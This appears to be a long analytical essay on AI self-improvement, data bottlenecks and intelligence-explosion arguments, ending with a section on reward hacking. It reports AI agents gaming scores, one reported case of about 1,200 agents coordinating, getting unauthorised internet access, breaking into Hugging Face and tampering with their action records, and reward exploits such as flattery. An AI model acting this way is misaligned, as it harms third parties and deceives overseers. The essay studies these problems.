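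A television showing random static fails the test for novelty, because once a viewer knows that every dot is random, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the output is novel but not learnable, because each channel is new and the earlier ones don't help the viewer predict it.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An aerospace student can learn from a series of new aircraft designs, while a mouse can't, and a far more knowledgeable alien might find nothing new in them. If people could no longer follow an AI system's discoveries, the system would therefore stop being open-ended for them, even if it kept making discoveries. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, since people can't guide a system whose results they don't understand.

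A system can usually improve at a fixed game only up to a limit. A program that has learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly can't get any better. Go also has a best strategy, but the game is so large that no program is known to have reached it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, although all of these strategies were for Go.

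A huge number of tasks isn't enough for open-ended improvement either. AdA, a DeepMind agent, practised in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, and the novelty of its skills began to level off after about a month of training. The tasks were variations on a limited set of games, and the agent's neural network was too small to keep learning.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended, because an observer who has learned to predict the dataset would eventually find nothing new in the output. AI work in mathematics in 2026 weakens this argument, since a model can combine ideas from old text into proofs that nobody has written. Hughes and colleagues allow for this possibility if something outside the model checks whether the new combinations are valid.

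### Four conditions for continued improvement

Most attempts at something new fail, so a system needs a cheap way to check each one. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, finding a success takes about $100 of checking at a cent per check, or $10 million at $1,000 per check.

Open-ended improvement also needs an endless supply of tasks, because any single task with a score has a best possible answer. The method of checking answers must still work when they are better than any human's. If people judge the answers, improvement stops or goes in the wrong direction once they can no longer tell which answer is better.

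Finally, skills must carry over from one task to the next, so that practice on easier problems helps the system solve harder ones. Absolute Zero's coding practice, for example, also improved its maths.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed to test whether AI systems can work out new rules, provides more recent evidence that skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the games came out. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9 per cent, using software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. On 96 per cent of the levels it completed, it used fewer actions than the median person. However, developers could prepare for this kind of game once it was public, so the score doesn't show how well the model would handle a completely different kind of task.

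Skill at coding is a poor guide to judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests how well models choose between two ways to continue a long task. Among 11 models, GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on a standard coding benchmark but second on this test, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on the coding benchmark and tenth on this test. The two rankings were positively correlated, though the strength of the correlation is very uncertain with so few models.

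| Domain | Cheap check | Endless tasks | Check works above human level | Skills carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes, the rules | No, each game has a best strategy | Yes | Very little |
| Mathematics | Yes, for formal proofs | Yes, though many are pointless | Yes for correctness, no for interest | Widely within mathematics |
| Programming | Yes, where tests exist | Yes | As far as the tests or specification go | Yes, including to maths |
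| Algorithm and chip design | Usually, by running or simulating the design | Yes, but people set up most of them | Yes, for measured speed or size | Partly |
| AI research | Yes, for small experiments with a score | Yes | Yes for measured results, no for the worth of an idea | Partly |
| Forecasting | Cheap but slow | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Drug discovery | No | Yes | Yes, in trials | Partly |
| Management or law | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Unclear |

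Self-play has worked best in board games, which meet only two of the conditions. Their exact rules and quick results let a program become superhuman, but they also confine what it learns to the game.

### Evolving programs against a score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms by repeatedly changing computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts, a language model that rewrites some of the best programs so far and an evaluator that runs and scores the new versions. The best versions become the starting point for further changes. To avoid collecting near-copies, the system can evolve several groups of programs separately or keep the best program of each type.

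One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works for complex numbers. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied by applying the same method repeatedly, so the reduction grows with size. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of splitting would take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer.

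According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has also been used for scheduling jobs in data centres, designing circuits, and speeding up the matrix calculations that AI models depend on. These problems suit it because a program's speed can be measured even if no one understands why it is faster. A simulation can test a circuit quickly, but checking the physical chip takes longer because manufacturing it takes months.

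The method works without Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

AlphaEvolve can find something new on each problem, but people still supply the problems, along with a first program and an evaluator for each. Choosing what the evaluator should reward can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and finding rewards that led to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers who used it to speed up encryption on Google's chips also provided the instructions, starting code and evaluator.

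### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system could improve faster if each improvement also made it better at finding the next one. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

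The system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent reads records of its own failed tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive, from which the system picks the next agent to modify. High scorers with few descendants are the most likely to be picked, but any agent can be. This matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The line leading to the best agent included two changes that lowered the score.

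After 80 rounds, the agent completed 50 per cent of the software repairs on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. It had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Some of the apparent gain on the 50 tasks therefore probably came from selecting agents that happened to do well on them.

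The changes to the code also helped other models. The main search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when the agents ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues always used the original agent to make the changes, progress soon slowed, which supports the idea that better agents are better at improving agents.

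However, the language model's weights never changed. The researchers also fixed the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing agents. One run took about two weeks, and its benchmark score could not exceed 100 per cent. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. In Hyperagents, the procedure for making changes can also be changed, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

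### Learning how to learn

A learning rule tells a system how to change its weights after each experience. People usually design these rules by hand, as with DeepSeek's group-relative formula for comparing answers. A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) replaced the hand-designed rule with a second neural network, the meta-network, which learns a good rule.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first rule is useless. Hundreds of agents use this rule to learn, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they perform, calculates how changing the meta-network would have made them learn better, makes that change, and repeats the process. The finished rule can then train new agents in environments that were not used to discover it.

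Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, using a larger and harder collection. They report that the rules matched or beat many human-designed ones, including on games not used to discover them. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters than those used in the discovery process, and they improved as the researchers added more, and more varied, environments.

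In this experiment, the learning method came from a feedback signal, but people still chose the environments, the rewards and the procedure for training the meta-network. The tests used games with frequent, exact scores, so they don't show that the same approach would find a better way to train a language model on open-ended work.

### Automated safety research

Some AI safety research also has a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, in small open models.

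Five agents worked on each failure in parallel and could read one another's results. An agent wrote a short paper proposing a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model. For each of three to five safety benchmarks, the score measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

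(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one and none on the other scores 0, while one that closes 40 per cent on both scores 0.4. The ordinary average is 0.4 for both methods.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour,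 compared with $150 for a researcher, so trying 150 methods is affordable.

The scores kept rising, but the methods did not become more varied. In the sycophancy runs, 98 per cent of the proposals used the same basic approach from the existing literature. Requiring more novel methods led to a much better result on power seeking in a separate audit but a worse one on sycophancy. The agents are therefore good at making progress towards a known goal, which is very useful but different from producing new kinds of ideas indefinitely.

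The work also depended on benchmarks that people had built and checked. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A few agents tried to cheat. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make it impossible to test hundreds of remedies in a weekend.

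In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so the score may overstate how safe the model had become.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers must also decide which questions deserve an experiment, and AI systems are much worse at this than at solving well-defined problems. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of 50 well-defined, unpublished physics problems, each with an answer that a program or person could check. Most would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98 per cent right for less than $3 per problem.

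In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement where no such answer exists. They asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a confident researcher had preferred one by at least two points out of five. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most models were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

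Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near 50 per cent, although both were then among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used little reasoning and no web search. People and models might both do better with more time.

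Other tests had similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with human papers published in 2026. The models found many of the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind comparisons, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the papers on chance of success. The proposals least like any human paper did worst, so the models had not simply found good ideas that people had missed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 leading models to judge the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals and reports that they were persistently too optimistic.

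A model trained to agree with researchers' preferences would be limited by their judgement. TASTE would penalise a model for correctly preferring a proposal that most researchers underrate. Experimental results would be a better signal. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a research idea will work before anyone runs the experiment, which would turn part of research judgement into forecasting.

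### Forecasting has true answers that arrive late

When a model predicts whether a country will hold an election before June, we will know by June whether it was right. This check works no matter how good the forecaster is, and new questions arise every day.

A simple scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its honest estimate. If it gives an event the probability p, its penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

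q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The second part remains even for a perfect forecaster, because some events are partly random.

That randomness makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose one model forecasts 70 per cent and another 60 per cent for events that happen 70 per cent of the time. The better model's average penalty is lower by only 0.01, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take over 300 independent questions. A developer can ask them all at once, but if each takes three months to resolve, the first result still takes three months.

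A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by testing a model on events that happened after its training data ends. But the model must not find the outcomes through a search engine, and the supply of questions is limited to events that have already happened.

AI systems can get better at forecasting despite slow feedback, because general improvements in reasoning and searching for information should also improve their forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests that compare AI systems with people. Professional forecasters had a clear lead in the early contests, but those results are weak evidence about newer models.

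### When checks are expensive or depend on opinion

A drug trial can show that a medicine works even if no scientist could have designed it or can explain it. Trials often take years, though. Laboratory tests are cheaper, but a drug that works in cells may fail in patients, and the results aren't always clear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

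In management, even waiting may not show clearly whether a decision worked. If a company prospers after a reorganisation, nobody knows how it would have done without one. In law, success often depends on persuading a judge, whose ruling is itself a human opinion. A brilliant legal argument would earn the same reward as a bad one if no judge accepted it.

Current models are also less reliable at ordinary work than their results in mathematics might suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often misjudges what its user wants, even though it can solve extremely hard problems.

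Some parts of these jobs are easy to check automatically. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists and that the quotation matches the ruling, so a model could practise citing cases accurately without a lawyer's help. It is much harder to score whether the client should have settled out of court.

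## Does the need for human data prevent runaway AI improvement?

The need for human data will probably slow runaway AI improvement but is unlikely to prevent it. AI research happens mostly on computers, and programs can score much of it, so AI systems can get better at it without waiting for people. Most other work doesn't leave a computer record to learn from, and superhuman skill at AI research might not carry over quickly to that work.

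Runaway improvement here means a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and progress accelerates without much new hardware. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Zenil's theorem about models that learn from their own output doesn't rule this out, because an AI system that runs experiments gets outside feedback from each one.

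### Reed's case for slow deployment

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superhuman ability at everything else would soon follow.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. Models can pass a bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which would be strange if they were gaining one general ability. Companies also pay for training environments that each fix a single observed weakness and take an engineer about a week to build. Reed argues that companies wouldn't need so many of these environments if practice at one skill improved all the others.

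Reed then argues that the data for practising most jobs doesn't exist. The web is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but contains few records of people doing it step by step. Claude, for example, writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but plays it rather badly. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. Learning more from each example would not help in other fields, because there are no examples to learn from.

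Reed gives two reasons to doubt that an AI system could simulate the missing data. A system that has never seen the real job can't tell whether its practice is working. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. A system improving itself in isolation would get better at its tests and only seem to approach superintelligence. The essay's title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

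His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge no central planner has. Nobody knows whether customers will like a new restaurant until they eat there, and some of their preferences form only when they face the choice. Reed illustrates this with the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks planning each twelve-hour game, and his plans are useless within about five minutes of playing real opponents.

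On this view, superintelligence can't arrive until companies put AI to work across the economy, which is slow and expensive. Reed calls this "great news" and invites readers to trust the argument less because it may be wishful thinking.

The claim about practice is partly right. Practice on coding problems has improved models' mathematics, so skills do transfer, but the clearest cases are between subjects where a program can check the answers. AI's successes in mathematics fit Reed's exception for work that consists of text. His argument from markets doesn't cover all of his own examples. Customers decide whether a restaurant succeeds, but not whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease. An AI system would need experiments to find that out, and robots could run some of them. Much of Reed's case therefore shows that AI depends on the real world, not that it depends on people.

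### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, answers this kind of argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A company training a model to build financial spreadsheets might have too few example spreadsheets (quantity) or only mediocre ones (quality). Or it might have thousands of excellent finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them (coverage), in which case collecting more finished spreadsheets would not help.

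Davidson thinks the quantity of data matters least during an intelligence explosion. Progress in AI software means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Reed objects that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data. Davidson accepts that this may be true, so he worries more about data quality.

He answers the claim about practice by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, was built for text but also works for images and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, and people now use it to study string theory. Automated researchers could therefore develop a better learning algorithm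 on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few real jobs, and keep the version that transfers best.

This is a good answer to Reed's doubt that anyone could perfect a learning algorithm inside a data centre. It doesn't remove the need for data about each job, since AlphaZero still had to have the rules of Go to learn Go. Davidson agrees, and argues that the data would be quick to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce

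1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience. An algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would have far more than it needed.

The total is less impressive than it sounds, because it consists of a thousand four-month stretches, none of which would show how a five-year investment turned out. The recordings would also show only human-level work, so a system would need feedback on results to go further. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million volunteers. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first round of training would probably fail. Developers would then need more time to learn how to use the recordings, and he expects delays like this to add up to years.

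Companies may also refuse to share their data. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives the example of three firms that each earn $1 a year in the sandwich industry, one selling bread, one butter and one cheese. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, of which the third firm takes $4 because everyone now needs what it has. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out. So the deal may collapse even though all three could gain. Davidson still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because firms that held out would lose to rivals that shared their data.

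### Where Davidson expects delays

Davidson concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try. If skills transfer poorly from one task to another, developers would have to build training tasks for most parts of a very varied job.

Davidson expects two further delays once automated research is under way. The first comes from what he calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can get from experts or from existing human work. Today a company can improve its data by hiring former bankers to build financial models, or by having an AI system recreate complex software that people wrote. To go beyond the ceiling, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by setting tasks that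 are easier to check than to solve. He thinks this is possible but harder.

He calls the other delay a paradigm tax. Current models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, models will have nothing comparable to train on. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, because today's models need many varied examples to learn an idea properly. AI systems could write the missing tutorials and programs, but this would take computing power, and models often learn less well from machine-written text than from human text. The delay would disappear once AI systems could learn a new idea from as few examples as a person needs.

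Overall, Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

### Does a constant handicap leave acceleration intact?

Davidson's main claim is that progress would still accelerate despite a shortage of data. Suppose that without the shortage, three successive improvements in AI would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the shortage makes every step 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each step still takes half as long as the one before. But if the shortage multiplies the first step's time by 1.5, the second's by 3 and the third's by 6, every step takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

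| Handicap from missing data | Step 1, months | Step 2, months | Step 3, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Every step takes 50 per cent longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Starts at nothing, multiplies by 1.5 each step | 12 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Starts at nothing, doubles each step | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Progress can still accelerate somewhat while the handicap grows. If the steps in the third row continued forever, they would total 48 months, twice the first row's 24. Davidson's twofold limit therefore allows for a handicap that grows moderately, though he doesn't expect one.

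The same point has a more general form. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model how quickly AI software improves when better software speeds up further research. If A is the efficiency of the software, a simple version of their model is

dA/dt = kA^E

where k is a constant and E measures how strongly past progress speeds up new progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before. With E = 2, that gives the 12, 6 and 3 months in the table. Progress accelerates whenever E is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate when E equals 1, and slows below that.

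A constant handicap lowers k but does not change E. A handicap that doubles every time A doubles reduces E by 1, which leaves the three steps of 12 months. Davidson in effect claims that missing data affects only k.

His argument, set out in the Forethought footnotes, is that above the ceiling neither the next step nor the one after it can draw on human data, so both are harder to the same degree. He also considers that the ceiling may already be slowing progress as data gets close to it. If so, existing forecasts would include the slowdown, and passing the ceiling would make progress faster than expected.

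The argument's weak point is its assumption that the lack of human data matters equally at every level of capability. People may be able to check the work of a system slightly more capable than they are, but not the work of a much more capable one. But more capable systems should also be better at building their own tasks and checks. We need evidence to determine which effect is larger.

### Which case does the evidence suggest?

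Whether the lack of human data becomes a greater handicap as AI improves seems to depend on who or what checks the work. A program that measures how fast software runs is as reliable for a superhuman design as for a poor one, so the handicap stays roughly constant. Judgements by models have tended to become less reliable, which makes the handicap grow. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, majority votes became less accurate as tasks got harder, and the judge that Gupta and Joshi cite missed far more of a stronger model's mistakes than of a weaker one's.

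Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help AI research most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take more resources to test. Progress could therefore speed up, then slow again once the easy gains run out. For instance, if chips spend half their time on useful calculation, perfect software could only double their speed.

Past progress makes this a serious concern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most innovations in training language models improved efficiency less than 1.5-fold. Changes of architecture, the basic design of the network, were rare and separated by long periods of small refinements. The paradigm tax would also be highest for new architectures, since nobody would have written about them.

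There is little sign yet that a lack of data is holding back the automation of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite figures from Anthropic showing that the share of research and development work AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They conclude that data could be a bottleneck, but less so in AI research, where an agent can quickly test a change, than in fields such as biology.

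The feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with an index from Epoch AI and calculated that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and they report ample evidence that the effect has been growing.

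Whether progress would accelerate after full automation depends on a quantity called r, which compares the growth of research output with the growth of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

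Limited computing power may be a bigger obstacle than data. Many improvements to algorithms work better in larger training runs, but an explosion driven by software alone would happen without much larger runs. Davidson suggests that this might halve r and could very plausibly block the explosion. Halving the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite would give 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold.

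Other abilities might lag even if there is a real explosion in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency adds 10 points to a model's score on management, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 points, even if the doublings keep getting faster. Reed predicts something close to this, and the most likely cause would be a lack of data about management.

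The evidence therefore suggests that the handicap stays nearly constant for the parts of AI research that a program can score, but grows for choosing research directions. If so, Davidson's twofold limit is plausible for the scorable work but stated too confidently for choosing directions. No one has measured the handicap directly.

### Patel on learning at work

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, bases his doubts about runaway AI improvement on how much data AI systems need. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He says in the podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many.

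Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. In a standard formula, a language model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

error = c + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

where a, b and c are constants. When a developer chooses the cheapest mix of size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error. That would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is tiny next to a million.

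Patel accepts that this inefficiency matters little for common tasks, since a company can train a model once and use it billions of times. It matters more for the parts of a job specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and no one would build a training programme for each small task that a human assistant can learn in an afternoon.

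Patel expects most progress to come from continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as it works. In what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", copies of an AI system would do many different jobs and pool what they learned in one model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he estimates that it may take another 5 to 10 years for AI systems to learn on the job as well as people do. He also expects diminishing returns from adding copies, because the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to learn much that the others haven't.

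Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers could invent human-like learning while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. A reader of Davidson's essay similarly objected that good research judgement may require efficient learning from the start, because it has to keep up with a moving field. These are good reasons to expect a delay before runaway improvement, but weaker reasons to think it could never happen, because a search process can find an ability it doesn't have. Evolution produced human learning without being able to learn as people do, and Oh and colleagues' system, from a random start, discovered rules for learning Atari games.

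### Lambert on lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to speed up AI research without causing runaway improvement. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because friction weakens each round of improvement.

One source of friction is that AI systems are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert gives an example in an earlier Interconnects essay. Researchers developing a model called Tülu 3 found that a small set of machine-written examples about following instructions also improved its maths. No existing score would have led them to this, and Lambert calls it a lucky find.

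Another is that large numbers of AI agents are hard to use well. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest similar ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

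1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.9 and k = 100, research becomes only 9.2 times as fast, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old speed. Even infinitely fast agents could not make research more than 10 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that making AI research more efficient eventually stops helping unless AI also learns to do more of the tasks. If the remaining tasks are those with the least data, such as choosing what to study, a shortage of data could cap the speed-up for some time.

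Lambert's last source of friction is that companies have limited computing power, and people will keep deciding who gets it. Those people are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to an unsupervised AI project.

One reader replied to Lambert's earlier essay that forecasts of an explosion already account for messy research. These forecasts assume AI systems that beat people at the whole job of AI research, including working with data and finding new methods, and they allow several years of ordinary human research to get there. Lambert's frictions are therefore strongest against the claim that better coding alone would cause an explosion, but they don't show that AI will never learn the other parts of the job.

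Lambert and Patel both expect slower progress, but they disagree about how much continual learning matters, so their consensus is weaker than it appears. Lambert has argued in Interconnects that continual learning makes little difference to the current path, because larger systems will eventually do something indistinguishable from it.

### Would slower or more visible progress be safer?

If the need for human data stopped improvement, people would have time to study systems that were no longer changing much, and could rule out the fastest routes to losing control. Such systems could still do harm, since a company could run millions of copies of a model that was only as skilled as a human expert. But AI has already gone beyond human data in board games and mathematics, so a complete stop is plausible only for skills that no outside signal can score.

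A slowdown is much more likely, and its value depends on what people do with the extra time. Stretching an explosion from six months to a year would help a laboratory investigate a worrying result, but would barely help a government that takes three years to pass a law. The delays Reed expects would matter more. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients. A few extra years would help most with defences of that kind.

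The slowdown would also be uneven, because some dangerous skills, such as hacking, are among the easiest to practise on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through an improvised message board, got internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

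Reed's argument also implies that outsiders would see superintelligence coming. If AI has to learn in shops, factories and offices, the public will notice its growing abilities, and organisations with valuable data will have bargaining power. He concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to how AI companies use their models internally.

That conclusion goes too far, because companies depend least on outsiders for AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of this research without anyone outside knowing. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report measures such as the share of research contributions that come from AI.

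In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that learning from deployment would shorten the delay before companies release their best models, because a company that held one back would miss months of experience. But people would then be using systems that changed every day. A safety test before release would be little guide to how the same model behaved a month later, so he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

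## What do models learn when the feedback signal can be gamed?

Models often learn to exploit flaws in the signal that trains them, which researchers call reward hacking. In some experiments they also learned more general behaviors, such as misbehaving in unrelated situations, or working out what the grader rewards and doing that even when their developers want something else. A model could therefore become more capable without human data while becoming less trustworthy. More human feedback would only partly fix this, because models learn to exploit people's ratings too.

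### Why high scores and good work come apart

Every feedback signal measures a stand-in for what developers want. In a 2016 example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

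The newer signals have similar weaknesses. In a simulator, an agent may learn to walk through a wall that should be solid. A coding model can pass a weak test by storing the expected answers instead of computing them. A proof checker may accept a trivial proof if someone has stated the theorem wrongly. A chatbot can win its users' approval with flattery, as GPT-4o did in 2025.

As with plans tested in a flawed simulator, stronger optimisation widens the gap between score and quality, because the highest scores tend to include the largest overestimates. Suppose a grader's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top scorer among ten answers will score about 22 points above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 11 points above the mean. Among 1,000 answers, those figures rise to about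 46 and 23. Quality still improves, but the score now overstates it by about 23 points instead of 11.

An exploit can do more damage than a random error because the model can learn it instead of doing the real work. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that always gets full marks, while honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. The chance of finding the trick is 1 per cent in 100 attempts and 95 per cent in 30,000. Once the model has found it, training favours the trick because it scores five times as much on average as honest work. A longer training run can then produce higher scores but worse work, and so can a more capable model that finds tricks sooner.

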